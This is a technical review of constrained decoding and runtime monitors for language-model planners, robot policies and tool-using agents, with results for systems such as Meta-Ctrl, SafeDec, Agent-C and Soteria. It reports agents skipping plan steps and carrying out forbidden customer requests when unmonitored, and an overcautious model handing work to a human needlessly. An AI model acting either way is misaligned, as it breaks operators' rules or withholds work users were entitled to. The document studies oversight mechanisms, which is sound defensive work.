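Computing this chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Ctrl-G instead estimates it with a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler text generator. At each step, this generator is in one of *h* hidden states, and the probabilities of the token it produces and the state it moves to next depend only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues train it on samples from the language model so that it roughly imitates the language model's output.

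The generator and the automaton both have a finite number of states, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text. For each hidden state *z* and automaton state *s*, it computes the chance of success *g*:

$$g_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\; g_{t+1}\bigl(z', \delta(s,x)\bigr).$$

Here δ(*s*, *x*) is the automaton's next state after token *x*. At the last position, *g* is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. For a text of *n* tokens and an automaton with *m* transitions, the amount of computation grows in proportion to *nmh*².

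The dishwasher example shows the effect even with a very crude estimate, based on a generator that picks one of five symbols (the four actions and "stop") at random each time. After GRAB, the ending PUTIN, CLOSE, stop has a probability of 1/125. The plan can also include one more OPEN, CLOSE before stopping, which adds 1/3125, for a total of 26/3125. After CLOSE, the only ending that fits is OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE, stop, with a probability of 1/3125. Multiplying the numerators by the model's own probabilities gives weights of 0.4 × 26 = 10.4 for GRAB and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for CLOSE, so GRAB now has a probability of 95%.

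A poor estimate can lower a plan's quality by misranking valid continuations, but it can't make the plan invalid. As long as the generator gives every token some probability, the estimate is zero exactly when the automaton has no path to an accepting state. The software therefore never picks a token that leads to a dead end, and while a valid ending exists, at least one token has a weight above zero. If the estimates for GRAB and CLOSE were swapped, the robot would still load the plate, but only after wasting two actions.

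Zhang and colleagues show the difference in quality with a sentence that must end in "in the park". With pure masking, the model wrote unrelated text and then added the phrase ("an heavily secured.in the park"). Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Ctrl-G needs the full logits, so in practice it works with open-weight models. It leaves the language model unchanged and can use the same hidden Markov model for any constraint. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), a later application, describes training the hidden Markov model once, reusing it for all constraints and running Ctrl-G inside vLLM.

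Automaton constraints also work for models that fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents an algorithm that, in each round, treats the model's predictions for the blanks as independent and samples only from combinations that the automaton accepts. The algorithm guarantees that the output meets the constraint, but it doesn't cover context-free grammars.

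### Separating the actions from their spelling

Ctrl-G requires a single automaton for the whole constraint. For a household plan, that automaton has to both check the format of the text and track the state of the home. At every point inside a line like `{"GRAB":["plate"`, it needs a separate state for each possible arrangement of doors, hands and objects, so the number of format states is multiplied by the number of home states. For a typical VirtualHome task, Yidou-Weng and colleagues put the total at 350 million states, and the table of success chances would take 107 terabytes of memory.

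Their Meta-Ctrl, published in August 2026, uses two automata. The *syntax automaton* reads tokens and checks punctuation, action names and object names. A parser turns each complete action into a single symbol called a *meta-token*, such as GRAB(plate). The *semantic automaton* reads only these symbols. It tracks where the robot is, what it holds and which doors are open, and it accepts a plan when all the goals hold.

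The two automata still have to act together on every token, since the model writes tokens and not whole actions. Let γ be the syntax constraint, β the semantic constraint and *a* the action that the model is currently writing. The chance of meeting both is

$$p(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_{\le t})\; p(\gamma \mid x_{\le t}, a)\; p(\beta \mid a_1, \dots, a_{l-1}, a).$$

The first factor is the probability that the unfinished text becomes action *a*. The second is the probability that the text will be well-formed, and the third is the probability that a plan with these actions can meet the preconditions and the goal.

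Suppose the robot is holding a plate in front of a closed dishwasher, and PUT is a candidate for the next token. The model continues PUT as PUTIN 70% of the time and as PUTBACK, which sets the plate down, 30% of the time. PUTBACK leads to a valid plan half of the time, and PUTIN never does, because the door is closed. The factor for PUT is therefore 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The model can still generate PUT, but it can't generate IN immediately after it.

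This split is exact because the syntax automaton permits only one way of dividing each action into tokens, so once the actions are known, the tokens contain no further information about whether the plan reaches the goal. The three factors are still estimates from hidden Markov models. The split reduces the number of states from the product of the two automata's state counts to their sum, about 57,000. It also reduces memory use to 1.6 gigabytes and computation by a factor of about 1,900.

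Building the automata takes about three seconds per task. After that, the model generates tokens as fast as without constraints, at about 21 milliseconds each. Meta-Ctrl always picks the token with the highest weight and looks up to 40 actions ahead, which was enough for all but one of the 880 tasks in the main tests.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl on a real robot that had to load a mug, a cup and a pot into a dishwasher. Without Meta-Ctrl, the underlying small language model, Llama 3 8B, tried to put all three into the closed machine. With Meta-Ctrl, it planned to open the dishwasher first and then load the items one by one. The plan left the door open at the end because the goal required only that the dishes be inside.

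### Results on household tasks

The main tests use two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In each, the model writes either a list of actions or a list of subgoals, which are conditions to bring about in order. A third benchmark, WAH-NL, also uses VirtualHome tasks but has stricter execution rules. The table gives the percentage of plans that achieved the goal, followed by the percentage that ran to the end without an error.

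| Test (number of tasks) | Model alone | With Meta-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, actions (342) | 21.3 / 23.6 | 90.4 / 97.7 |
| VirtualHome, subgoals (338) | 48.8 / 58.0 | 89.9 / 93.5 |
| BEHAVIOR, actions (100) | 10 / 16 | 34 / 89 |
| BEHAVIOR, subgoals (100) | 22 / 29 | 36 / 66 |
| WAH-NL (100) | 0 / 1 | 47 / 100 |

The model was Llama 3 8B in the first four rows and Llama 3.1 8B in the last. On BEHAVIOR, most of the plans ran without errors, but only about a third achieved the goal, probably because the prompts provide less information for building the automaton. Only 24% of the preconditions follow from the prompt, compared with 82% on VirtualHome, where the prompt lists properties of each object, such as whether it opens or has a plug. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled part of the gap with BEHAVIOR's public catalogue of object types and a few general rules.

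The tests on a real robot, an xArm 7, covered three tasks, each run 20 times. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, and the robot completed the task in 51 runs. The other nine failed because the robot misidentified an object or fumbled a grasp. Without Meta-Ctrl, the model wrote three valid plans, and the robot completed the task in two runs.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues emphasise that their small model beats the strongest closed models on VirtualHome, but the closed models in that comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. In an appendix, they test models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.9% on VirtualHome actions, close to Meta-Ctrl's 90.4%. On BEHAVIOR actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 84%, while Meta-Ctrl scored 34% with Llama 3 8B and 40% with gpt-oss-20B, a larger open-weight model. Newer closed models than these now exist. For a task whose rules are only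 partly written down, a strong model with text-only access is therefore probably the better choice.

The experiments also don't test the simplest alternative, checking finished plans against the same rules and asking the model again when a plan fails. If attempts were independent, ten at a 21.3% success rate would succeed at least once 91% of the time, about as often as Meta-Ctrl does on VirtualHome actions. This model's attempts are far from independent, however. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues sampled 95,665 plans with little randomness for 70 BEHAVIOR-style prompts, they got only 58 different action sequences. On WAH-NL, where the model alone solved no tasks, asking again might not have helped at all.

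### Which part of the method matters

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, separates the contributions of the constraints, the lookahead and the language model. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Method | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax mask only | 1.4 | 0.0 | 12 | 19 |
| Search through the semantic automaton, no language model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |
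| Reachability mask | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Lookahead with a uniform estimate | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |
| Lookahead with a trained estimate (full method) | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |

With only a syntax mask, the model did worse on VirtualHome than with no constraint, even though 97% of its action plans ran without errors. It tended to write the shortest well-formed answer. When asked for the subgoals of turning on a light, it wrote only that the person should be next to the light, which was already true. This plan would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only violations.

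Most of the score on VirtualHome actions comes from the automaton. A breadth-first search through it, without a language model, solved 83.8% of the tasks, and the full method added less than seven points. The language model helped more on VirtualHome subgoals, where it added 17 points. On BEHAVIOR subgoals, plain search solved 52 tasks and the full method only 36, so the language model's choices made the plans worse. Where such an automaton already exists, searching it directly is worth trying before adding a language model.

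The reachability mask and the uniform estimate both rule out dead ends, and neither needs training. Their scores on VirtualHome actions differ by nine points because the uniform estimate also gives more weight to actions that leave more ways to finish.

Training the estimate added little and sometimes made results worse. Some tasks require actions that the language model almost never writes on its own, such as SLEEP and PLUGIN, which didn't occur once in about 100 million sampled tokens. An estimate that closely imitates the model therefore gives very low weights to plans that need these actions. The uniform estimate doesn't have this bias, and it makes Meta-Ctrl easier to transfer to other models. With fewer than 100 changed lines of code and no training, Yidou-Weng and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B from 50.8% to 90.7% on VirtualHome actions, and Gemma-3-12B from 47.5% to 89.4%.

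A classical planner given the benchmark's complete PDDL file solved only 47.2% of these tasks. It found a plan for nearly every problem as the file described it, but the file didn't always match what the simulator checked.

### When the automaton rejects every plan

Meta-Ctrl's automaton rejects 17 of the 100 reference plans for BEHAVIOR. Each rejected plan contains one action that a general rule forbids. For example, one rule treats buckets and baskets as having no lid, but reference plans include a step to open them before use. Yidou-Weng and colleagues kept the rule because it is true of real buckets, and accepted the lower score.

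If the automaton leaves no way to reach the goal, Meta-Ctrl falls back on the syntax automaton alone. The user still gets a plan, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy preconditions or reach the goal. In a benchmark, this fallback can only help the score. A system that has to be sound should instead return no plan, or at least label the plan as not guaranteed.

Both automata must also be finite, which excludes rules that need unlimited memory, such as arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities. A spending limit in whole cents would fit, but the automaton would need a separate state for every possible total. Someone has to write the semantic automaton for each family of tasks. Its guarantee covers only the state the robot believes it is in.

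### Searching ahead without a complete table

Tree search can look ahead without tabulating every state. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines a mask for PDDL preconditions with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries many continuations and explores the promising ones most. The program computes a new state only when the search reaches it. A plan that reaches the goal earns a reward. Any other plan gets a penalty for its length and its distance from the goal, which a standard planning heuristic estimates.

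In the dishwasher task, the search would try GRAB, run out of allowed actions with the plate still in the hand, and then try OPEN instead. The language model's probabilities determine which continuations the search tries first.

In ALFWorld, another household benchmark, the mask and the search each solved less than a third of the tasks alone, but over 95% together. The mask prevents the search from trying impossible actions, and the search directs the plan towards the goal. With open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the complete system solved 90.3% to 97.8% of the tasks in ALFWorld and 94.5% to 99.5% in VirtualHome. In these tests, the system first had to find the objects with a camera, and most failures happened at that stage.

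The guarantee is weaker than Meta-Ctrl's. Every plan is executable according to the PDDL file, but a search with a limited budget may fail to reach the goal even when a valid plan exists.

### Robots that choose one movement at a time

Some robot policies take camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug" and output movements directly, without writing a plan. SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe are three such policies for indoor navigation. They choose from a short list of movements, such as driving 20 centimetres forward or turning by 30 degrees. Each movement has a probability, so a program can mask movements the same way it masks words. But the rules are about positions and times, so the program has to predict where each movement would take the robot.

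Researchers had already used temporal logic to constrain language models that write robot plans. In SELP, Wu, Xiong and colleagues have a model translate a command into several formulas, then constrain decoding with the most common version. But these formulas are built from true-or-false facts, which can't express a condition like "within 10 centimetres of the goal". *Signal temporal logic* can, because its basic statements compare measured quantities with numbers. In its formulas, **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually", and either can have a time window. It also defines a *robustness* score, which is positive if a path satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. If a robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from a staircase and its closest approach is 80 centimetres, the robustness is 30 centimetres.

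Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, apply this logic to the three navigation policies. At each step, their program predicts the robot's next position for every possible movement. It uses a *unicycle model*, which treats the robot as a point that drives and turns. The hard version of SafeDec sets the logit of a movement to −∞ if the predicted path would break the rule. The soft version raises the logits according to the robustness $r_i$:

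$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}.$$

The constants α and β control how strongly safety counts. For example, suppose an unsafe movement has logit 2 and robustness −0.5, and a safe one has logit 1 and robustness 0.5. With α = 1 and β = 2, the probability of the safe movement rises from 27% to 75%. The soft version doesn't guarantee safety, because the robot would still take the unsafe movement a quarter of the time.

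Kapoor and colleagues tested three rules: avoiding forbidden regions, visiting one region before another, and never returning to a region. For comparison, they also tested a *filter*, which replaced any unsafe movement with a harmless default such as turning on the spot. The table shows averages over the three policies and three rules, with 200 simulated episodes for each combination.

| Method | Rule satisfied | Task completed |
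|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Filter | 100% | 71.3% |
| SafeDec, hard | 100% | 73.9% |
| SafeDec, soft | 91.6% | 78.4% |

Looking one step ahead is enough for a perfect score here because these rules have no dead ends. The robot can always stay safe by turning on the spot, which doesn't take it into any region. It may still fail its task if the way to the mug leads through a forbidden region.

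The guarantee assumes that the robot moves as the unicycle model predicts. When Kapoor and colleagues added errors of about 5% to the distance and 3% to the turns, the robots broke the rules slightly more often. Adding the hard version of the method to a policy already trained for safety cut a score for dangerous contact with objects from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%.

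### Deadlines

A rule like "reach the charger within 60 steps" does have dead ends. If the robot is 10 steps from the charger and has 12 steps left, it can take one step in the wrong direction and still arrive on time, but not two. The second step doesn't break the rule immediately, but it makes the deadline impossible to meet, which can be detected only by predicting further ahead.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, add a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. For every movement that the main policy might choose, a program simulates that movement and then lets the second policy take over until the deadline. If the simulated path satisfies the rule, the movement goes into a set *S*. The program then looks for the distribution π that is closest to the main policy's distribution $\pi_0$ and uses only movements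 in *S*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\sum_{b \in S}\pi_0(b)} \text{ for } a \in S, \qquad \pi(a) = 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

This method is ordinary masking with a better mask. It changes each individual choice as little as possible, but unlike Ctrl-G, it doesn't weight the movements by how likely the main policy is to finish well after each one.

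The robot is guaranteed to satisfy the rule if the second policy can satisfy it from the starting position and the model predicts every movement exactly. The second policy's first movement is then in *S*, so the set isn't empty. After any movement the robot picks from *S*, the second policy can still satisfy the rule from the new position, so the same argument applies again. A weak second policy that meets the starting condition preserves the guarantee but makes the mask stricter than necessary, because the program also forbids movements after which only a better policy could satisfy the rule.

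In one simulated house, the robot had to find a laptop and also visit three regions within 180 steps without entering any forbidden region. The policies alone never satisfied this rule in 200 runs each, since nothing told them about it. With the mask, they satisfied it every time. The cost in laptops found depended on both policies:

| Main policy | Alone | With the better second policy | With the other second policy |
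|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC learned only by imitating expert routes, which may explain why it did worst from positions it would never have chosen. The simulated robot moved exactly as the model predicted, so the perfect score confirms the proof but doesn't show how well the method would work on a real robot.

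### When the policy itself can't finish

Even if a way to the goal exists, the policy may be unable to find it. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe dead end as a movement after which the policy has no chance of finishing safely, even if another controller could. As in Ctrl-G, the ideal weight for a movement includes the probability of safe completion. For a robot, that probability depends on the policy's later choices and on the physical world, and estimating it would take many simulations at every step.

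The practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It intervenes only when the robot repeats a movement that has just failed or caused a collision, or is about to break an explicit prohibition. It then ranks up to 13 candidate movements by the policy's preference, the predicted local risk and the robot's recent history. The method gives no formal guarantee.

In six simulated settings, VICS-G lowered the total safety cost that the simulator assigns to unsafe events by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's success rate without VICS-G. An adaptation of SafeDec's soft version lowered the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points and episodes became shorter. In one search for an apple, the policy alone failed with a safety cost of 23, the SafeDec variant stopped early with a safety cost of 3, and VICS-G found the apple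 with a safety cost of 11.

VICS-G reduced the number of violations but barely raised safe success, the share of runs in which the robot fetched the object without any violation. In a test with slightly inaccurate movements, safe success was 28.6% with the policy alone, 28.9% with VICS-G and 23.1% with the SafeDec variant. In a separate test without those inaccuracies, adding a single round of simulated lookahead to VICS-G raised safe success from 27.9% to 30.2%.

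### Continuous movements

Many policies for robot arms output continuous numbers instead of choosing tokens from a list, so there are no tokens to mask. One option is to move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. *CS-Pi* (2026) points out that the result should also be plausible, meaning the policy might have chosen it itself. For example, if the policy would pass a glass on the left or the right, the nearest safe action may be a position just beside the glass that fits neither route. Sampling complete actions from the policy until one is safe keeps the result plausible, but takes too long when safe actions are rare.

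There is also less evidence for robot arms than for navigation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, found few studies that establish safety while a policy generates its actions. Formal support was weak for long tasks that involve contact with objects, where predicting position alone isn't enough to tell whether the gripper will break a glass.

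## Enforcing constraints while the plan is carried out

A plan can be valid when the verifier accepts it and still fail during execution. Suppose the robot has opened the dishwasher and picked up the plate, and then someone shuts the door. PUTIN is now impossible and the robot is stuck, although nothing was wrong with the plan. Other errors are present before the first action but only show up later. In their survey of robotic manipulation, Kim and colleagues point out that an early mistake about an object can stay hidden until the robot touches something several steps later.

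Software agents have a further problem, because their plans depend on information that becomes available only during execution. For example, whether an airline's agent may cancel a reservation depends on what the flown-status tool returns. No fixed list of calls is right for every passenger, so the plan needs branches. A branching plan helps only if the agent follows it, and in many systems a language model reads the plan and chooses each call itself, so it can skip a step.

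A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks each action before it runs and can block it. It needs the proposed action and a record of what has happened so far, but none of the model's probabilities, so text-only access is enough. It also needs control over the tools or motors so that the agent can't bypass it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement for robots. The paper also warns that a monitor for physical limits such as collisions can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous.

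### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that can only stop the program they watch. As *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) recounts, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which it does by stopping the program just before a step that would break the rule. It can't enforce a rule that the robot must eventually load the plate, because no single step breaks that rule and stopping the robot would leave the plate unloaded.

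Later monitors called *edit automata* can also suppress actions and insert others, so one could hold back the robot's actions until they form a complete valid plan and then release them all. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), edit automata with finitely many states can enforce a property exactly when it is recognised by a finite automaton in which every cycle contains an accepting state.

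The dishwasher goal fails this test. The robot can open and close the door any number of times before it touches the plate, and neither state in that cycle is accepting. A monitor that held those actions back would need unlimited memory to count them. Limiting plans to six actions removes the cycle, but holding back a whole plan then amounts to checking it before execution. Holding back the whole plan also doesn't work for an agent that needs the answer to its first call before it can choose the second.

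A *shield* is a monitor that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. To build one, a program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that aren't forbidden and shrinks it until nothing changes:

$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k \mid \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_k\}.$$

The shield allows an action only if the action is certain to lead to a state in the final set. If getting stuck counts as forbidden, the set excludes "hand, closed", so the shield replaces GRAB with OPEN at the start.

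The word "only" in the formula matters when other people can interfere. If someone might shut the door after any action, GRAB can lead to "hand, closed" even when the dishwasher is open, so the shield never allows it. The robot can then do nothing but open and close the door. Adding PUTDOWN to the list of actions would solve this problem, but the shield would still allow the robot to open and close the door forever. The shield only blocks bad steps, so the model or a planner has to choose steps that make progress.

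### Rules about a single action

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe, has one of the simplest rule languages. Each rule consists of an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The rule against opening the dishwasher during a wash could look like this:

```
rule @no_opening_during_wash
trigger OPEN
check is_washing
enforce stop
end
```

A rule can stop the agent, ask the user for permission, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. Conditions such as `is_washing` are short Python functions. AgentSpec hooks into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

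Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on household tasks in ten categories of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules in place.

A condition can depend on everything the agent has done so far, but the language has no built-in terms for "before" or "after". Whoever writes the rule "check the flown status before cancelling" has to write a function that searches the earlier calls, and a bug in that function can let the agent break the rule.

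### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rule language has operators for the order of tool calls. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in sequence. Rules can also compare the arguments of different calls, refer to the results of earlier calls, and use the tools' own data, such as how a customer paid for an order.

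When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record τ of calls so far and asks the solver Z3 whether the record and the rules Ψ can both be true:

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!] \ \text{ is satisfiable.}$$

The formula fixes the calls that have already happened and leaves later ones open, so Z3 checks whether some continuation obeys the rules. For example, if a rule says every opened file must be closed afterwards, Agent-C lets the model open a file because a later call could close it. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, no valid continuation remains, and Agent-C ends the session with an error status without closing the file. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules, but a run that ends in the error status may leave an obligation unmet, as the theory predicts.

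Agent-C comes in two versions. With an open-weight model, it steers generation directly, and when a call breaks a rule, it goes back to the start of that call and generates a new one. With a closed model, it discards the call and prompts the model again. Both versions give the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't require partial access to the model, but that access makes Agent-C more efficient. On a retail customer service benchmark, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of tasks without a violation in the open-weight version and 36.5% in the closed-model version, which used about two-thirds more output tokens per call.

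| | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Rule language | event, condition, response | order of calls, with their arguments, results and tool data |
| Access to the model | text only | text only; full logits for the faster version |
| Other access | hooks in the agent's software | control of tool calls, read access to the tools' data |
| Average time per task with Qwen3-32B (333 seconds without rules) | 409 seconds | 480 seconds |

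The times come from Kamath and colleagues' own tests on harmless customer-service tasks, and include any extra steps the agent takes after a block. Agent-C had no violations with any model, while AgentSpec, with the same policies written in its own language, kept 65% to 86% of tasks free of violations. For Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, the share of tasks completed without a violation was 25.5% with no monitor, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

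Stronger models gained less from the monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. The monitor helped more when the simulated customers tried to cheat. Sonnet 4.5 completed the forbidden request in 29% of 17 retail cases without the monitor and in none with it.

The rules in these tests were specific to each business. Generic rules can raise many more false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded agent runs, including 36,700 from the security benchmark AgentDojo, through temporal monitors. Its generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

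### Proving the plan before it runs

A monitor that blocks a call doesn't provide an alternative, and earlier actions may already have made the task impossible. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, combines a monitor with a plan that a program has verified in advance.

It uses two kinds of specification. A *tool contract* covers a single call, with a precondition that constrains the inputs and a postcondition that describes the result. A *policy formula*, such as the airline's rule about flown reservations, covers the whole record of calls. Policy formulas can also constrain where data comes from. One requires the amount of a refund to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure.

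The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a kind of flowchart. It has states, and each transition between them performs at most one action. A *guard* is a condition that decides which transition the agent may take. The faulty plan for cancelling a reservation looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
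| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and runs three checks. Each uses Σ(*s*), a formula containing everything known about the plan's variables when the plan reaches state *s*. For example, Σ(CHECK_RULES) contains the postconditions of the two earlier calls.

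The first check is that every call meets its tool's precondition. The next is that the plan can't get stuck. Each state must be reachable, and at least one of its guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$ must always be true:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n).$$

The faulty plan passes, since the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

The plan fails the last check, on policy. The Dafny program keeps a log of the calls to each tool that a policy formula mentions, with a step number, the inputs and the result. At the end of every path, each entry in the cancellation log must have an earlier entry in the flown-status log with the same reservation number and the result "true". The path to NOT_PERMITTED has no cancellations, so the formula holds. The path to DONE has one cancellation but an empty flown-status log, so the formula fails. Dafny reports the error, and Soteria sends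 it back to the model that wrote the plan.

To repair the plan, the model has to add a state that calls the flown-status tool and a guard that leads to NOT_PERMITTED if the passenger has already flown. Without the guard, the plan would continue whatever the tool returned, so Dafny couldn't prove that the logged result was "true".

Soteria handles results that are unknown in advance with a proof that covers every answer the tools could give under their contracts. The proof assumes that the contracts hold, so it still succeeds if the flown-status tool returns "true" for a passenger who has flown. Plans also can't contain loops.

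Long plans are hard to get right all at once, so Soteria keeps a library of verified *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny then verifies the larger plan using only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the limit of eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote everything itself. If a plan still fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified version and warns the agent about the rules left unproven.

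### Following the plan

A language model carries out the plan using a simplified flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, once a tool result shows that 26 hours have passed since booking, the branch that cancels the reservation disappears. The model may still deviate from the plan, which can be useful. If the customer also asks about a second reservation, the model can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. For high-stakes work, a strict mode blocks every call that isn't next in the plan.

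Before each call runs, the monitor adds the call to the record and tests the formulas that could forbid it. If the model tries to cancel straight after fetching the reservation, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing flown-status check. The model then makes the check, gets "true", and retries the cancellation, which goes through. The flowchart shows what should come next, so the model doesn't have to work out what to do from the error message alone.

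The monitor checks the formulas directly against the recorded calls, without a solver, and this takes negligible time compared with running the model. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, Soteria aborts the run because the proof no longer applies.

Some rules require a later action, such as reading back every file the agent writes. Dafny checks before execution that every path of the plan includes this step, and the monitor checks at the end that it happened. A monitor alone would detect a missing step only when the agent tried to finish.

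### How well Soteria works

In tests by He and colleagues, Soteria had no violations on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with any of four models. The alternatives were the unguarded model, a language-model judge (NeMo Guardrails), AgentSpec, and a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts, and none of them kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

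| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Toolathlon (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. The gains range from 4.7 points (two more tasks out of 43) to 43.9.

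He and colleagues count violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor has to score 100%. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The perfect score shows that the monitor enforces its formulas, but it is little evidence of compliance with rules that the formulas leave out. The 93% would also look different with other alternatives, since they didn't test Agent-C, which reached 100% in its own developers' experiments.

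The gains in completed tasks are more informative, because the monitor doesn't produce them automatically. The biggest gain was for Opus on retail tasks, where the unguarded model was too cautious. In one task it made eleven lookups and had everything it needed for an exchange, but passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that specified when to act, it always made the change. Much of this improvement therefore came from the guidance rather than the monitor's blocks.

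An ablation on the airline tasks adds Soteria's parts one at a time. Each cell gives the percentage completed without a violation, then the percentage of all tasks without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 / 74 | 32 / 54 |
| With Dafny verification | 46 / 80 | 32 / 56 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50 / 80 | 38 / 58 |
| With the monitor as well | 60 / 100 | 62 / 100 |

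The proof, the most elaborate part, added two points for one model and none for the other. The monitor added 10 points for the first model and 24 for the second. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the monitor's gain depends on having a verified plan to return to. For a user with limited time, the monitor is the part to build first.

Some of the differences are also uncertain. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower limit of three retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, if violations are ignored, Soteria completed fewer tasks than the unguarded agent with two of the models. Opus finished 30.2% of tasks on its own and 18.6% with Soteria, but most of the unguarded completions broke a rule.

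In the airline and retail tests, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded model because it writes a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, it was cheaper with all four models. Someone also has to write the specifications, which took a few hours per benchmark.

### The verifier tax

By contrast, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most settings fewer than 5% of customer-service agents' tasks ended both safely and correctly, even though a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. If that held in general, monitors would make agents safe mainly by stopping them from completing their tasks.

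The verifier in this study wasn't a formal one. Sah and colleagues used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and the same model planned, acted and judged its own actions under different prompts. In the version called TRIAD-SAFETY, the judge also received the company's rules. The agent got up to three attempts at each step, after which the system accepted the last one regardless. These are the results with no verifier and with TRIAD-SAFETY, averaged over three runs:

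| Model and domain | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
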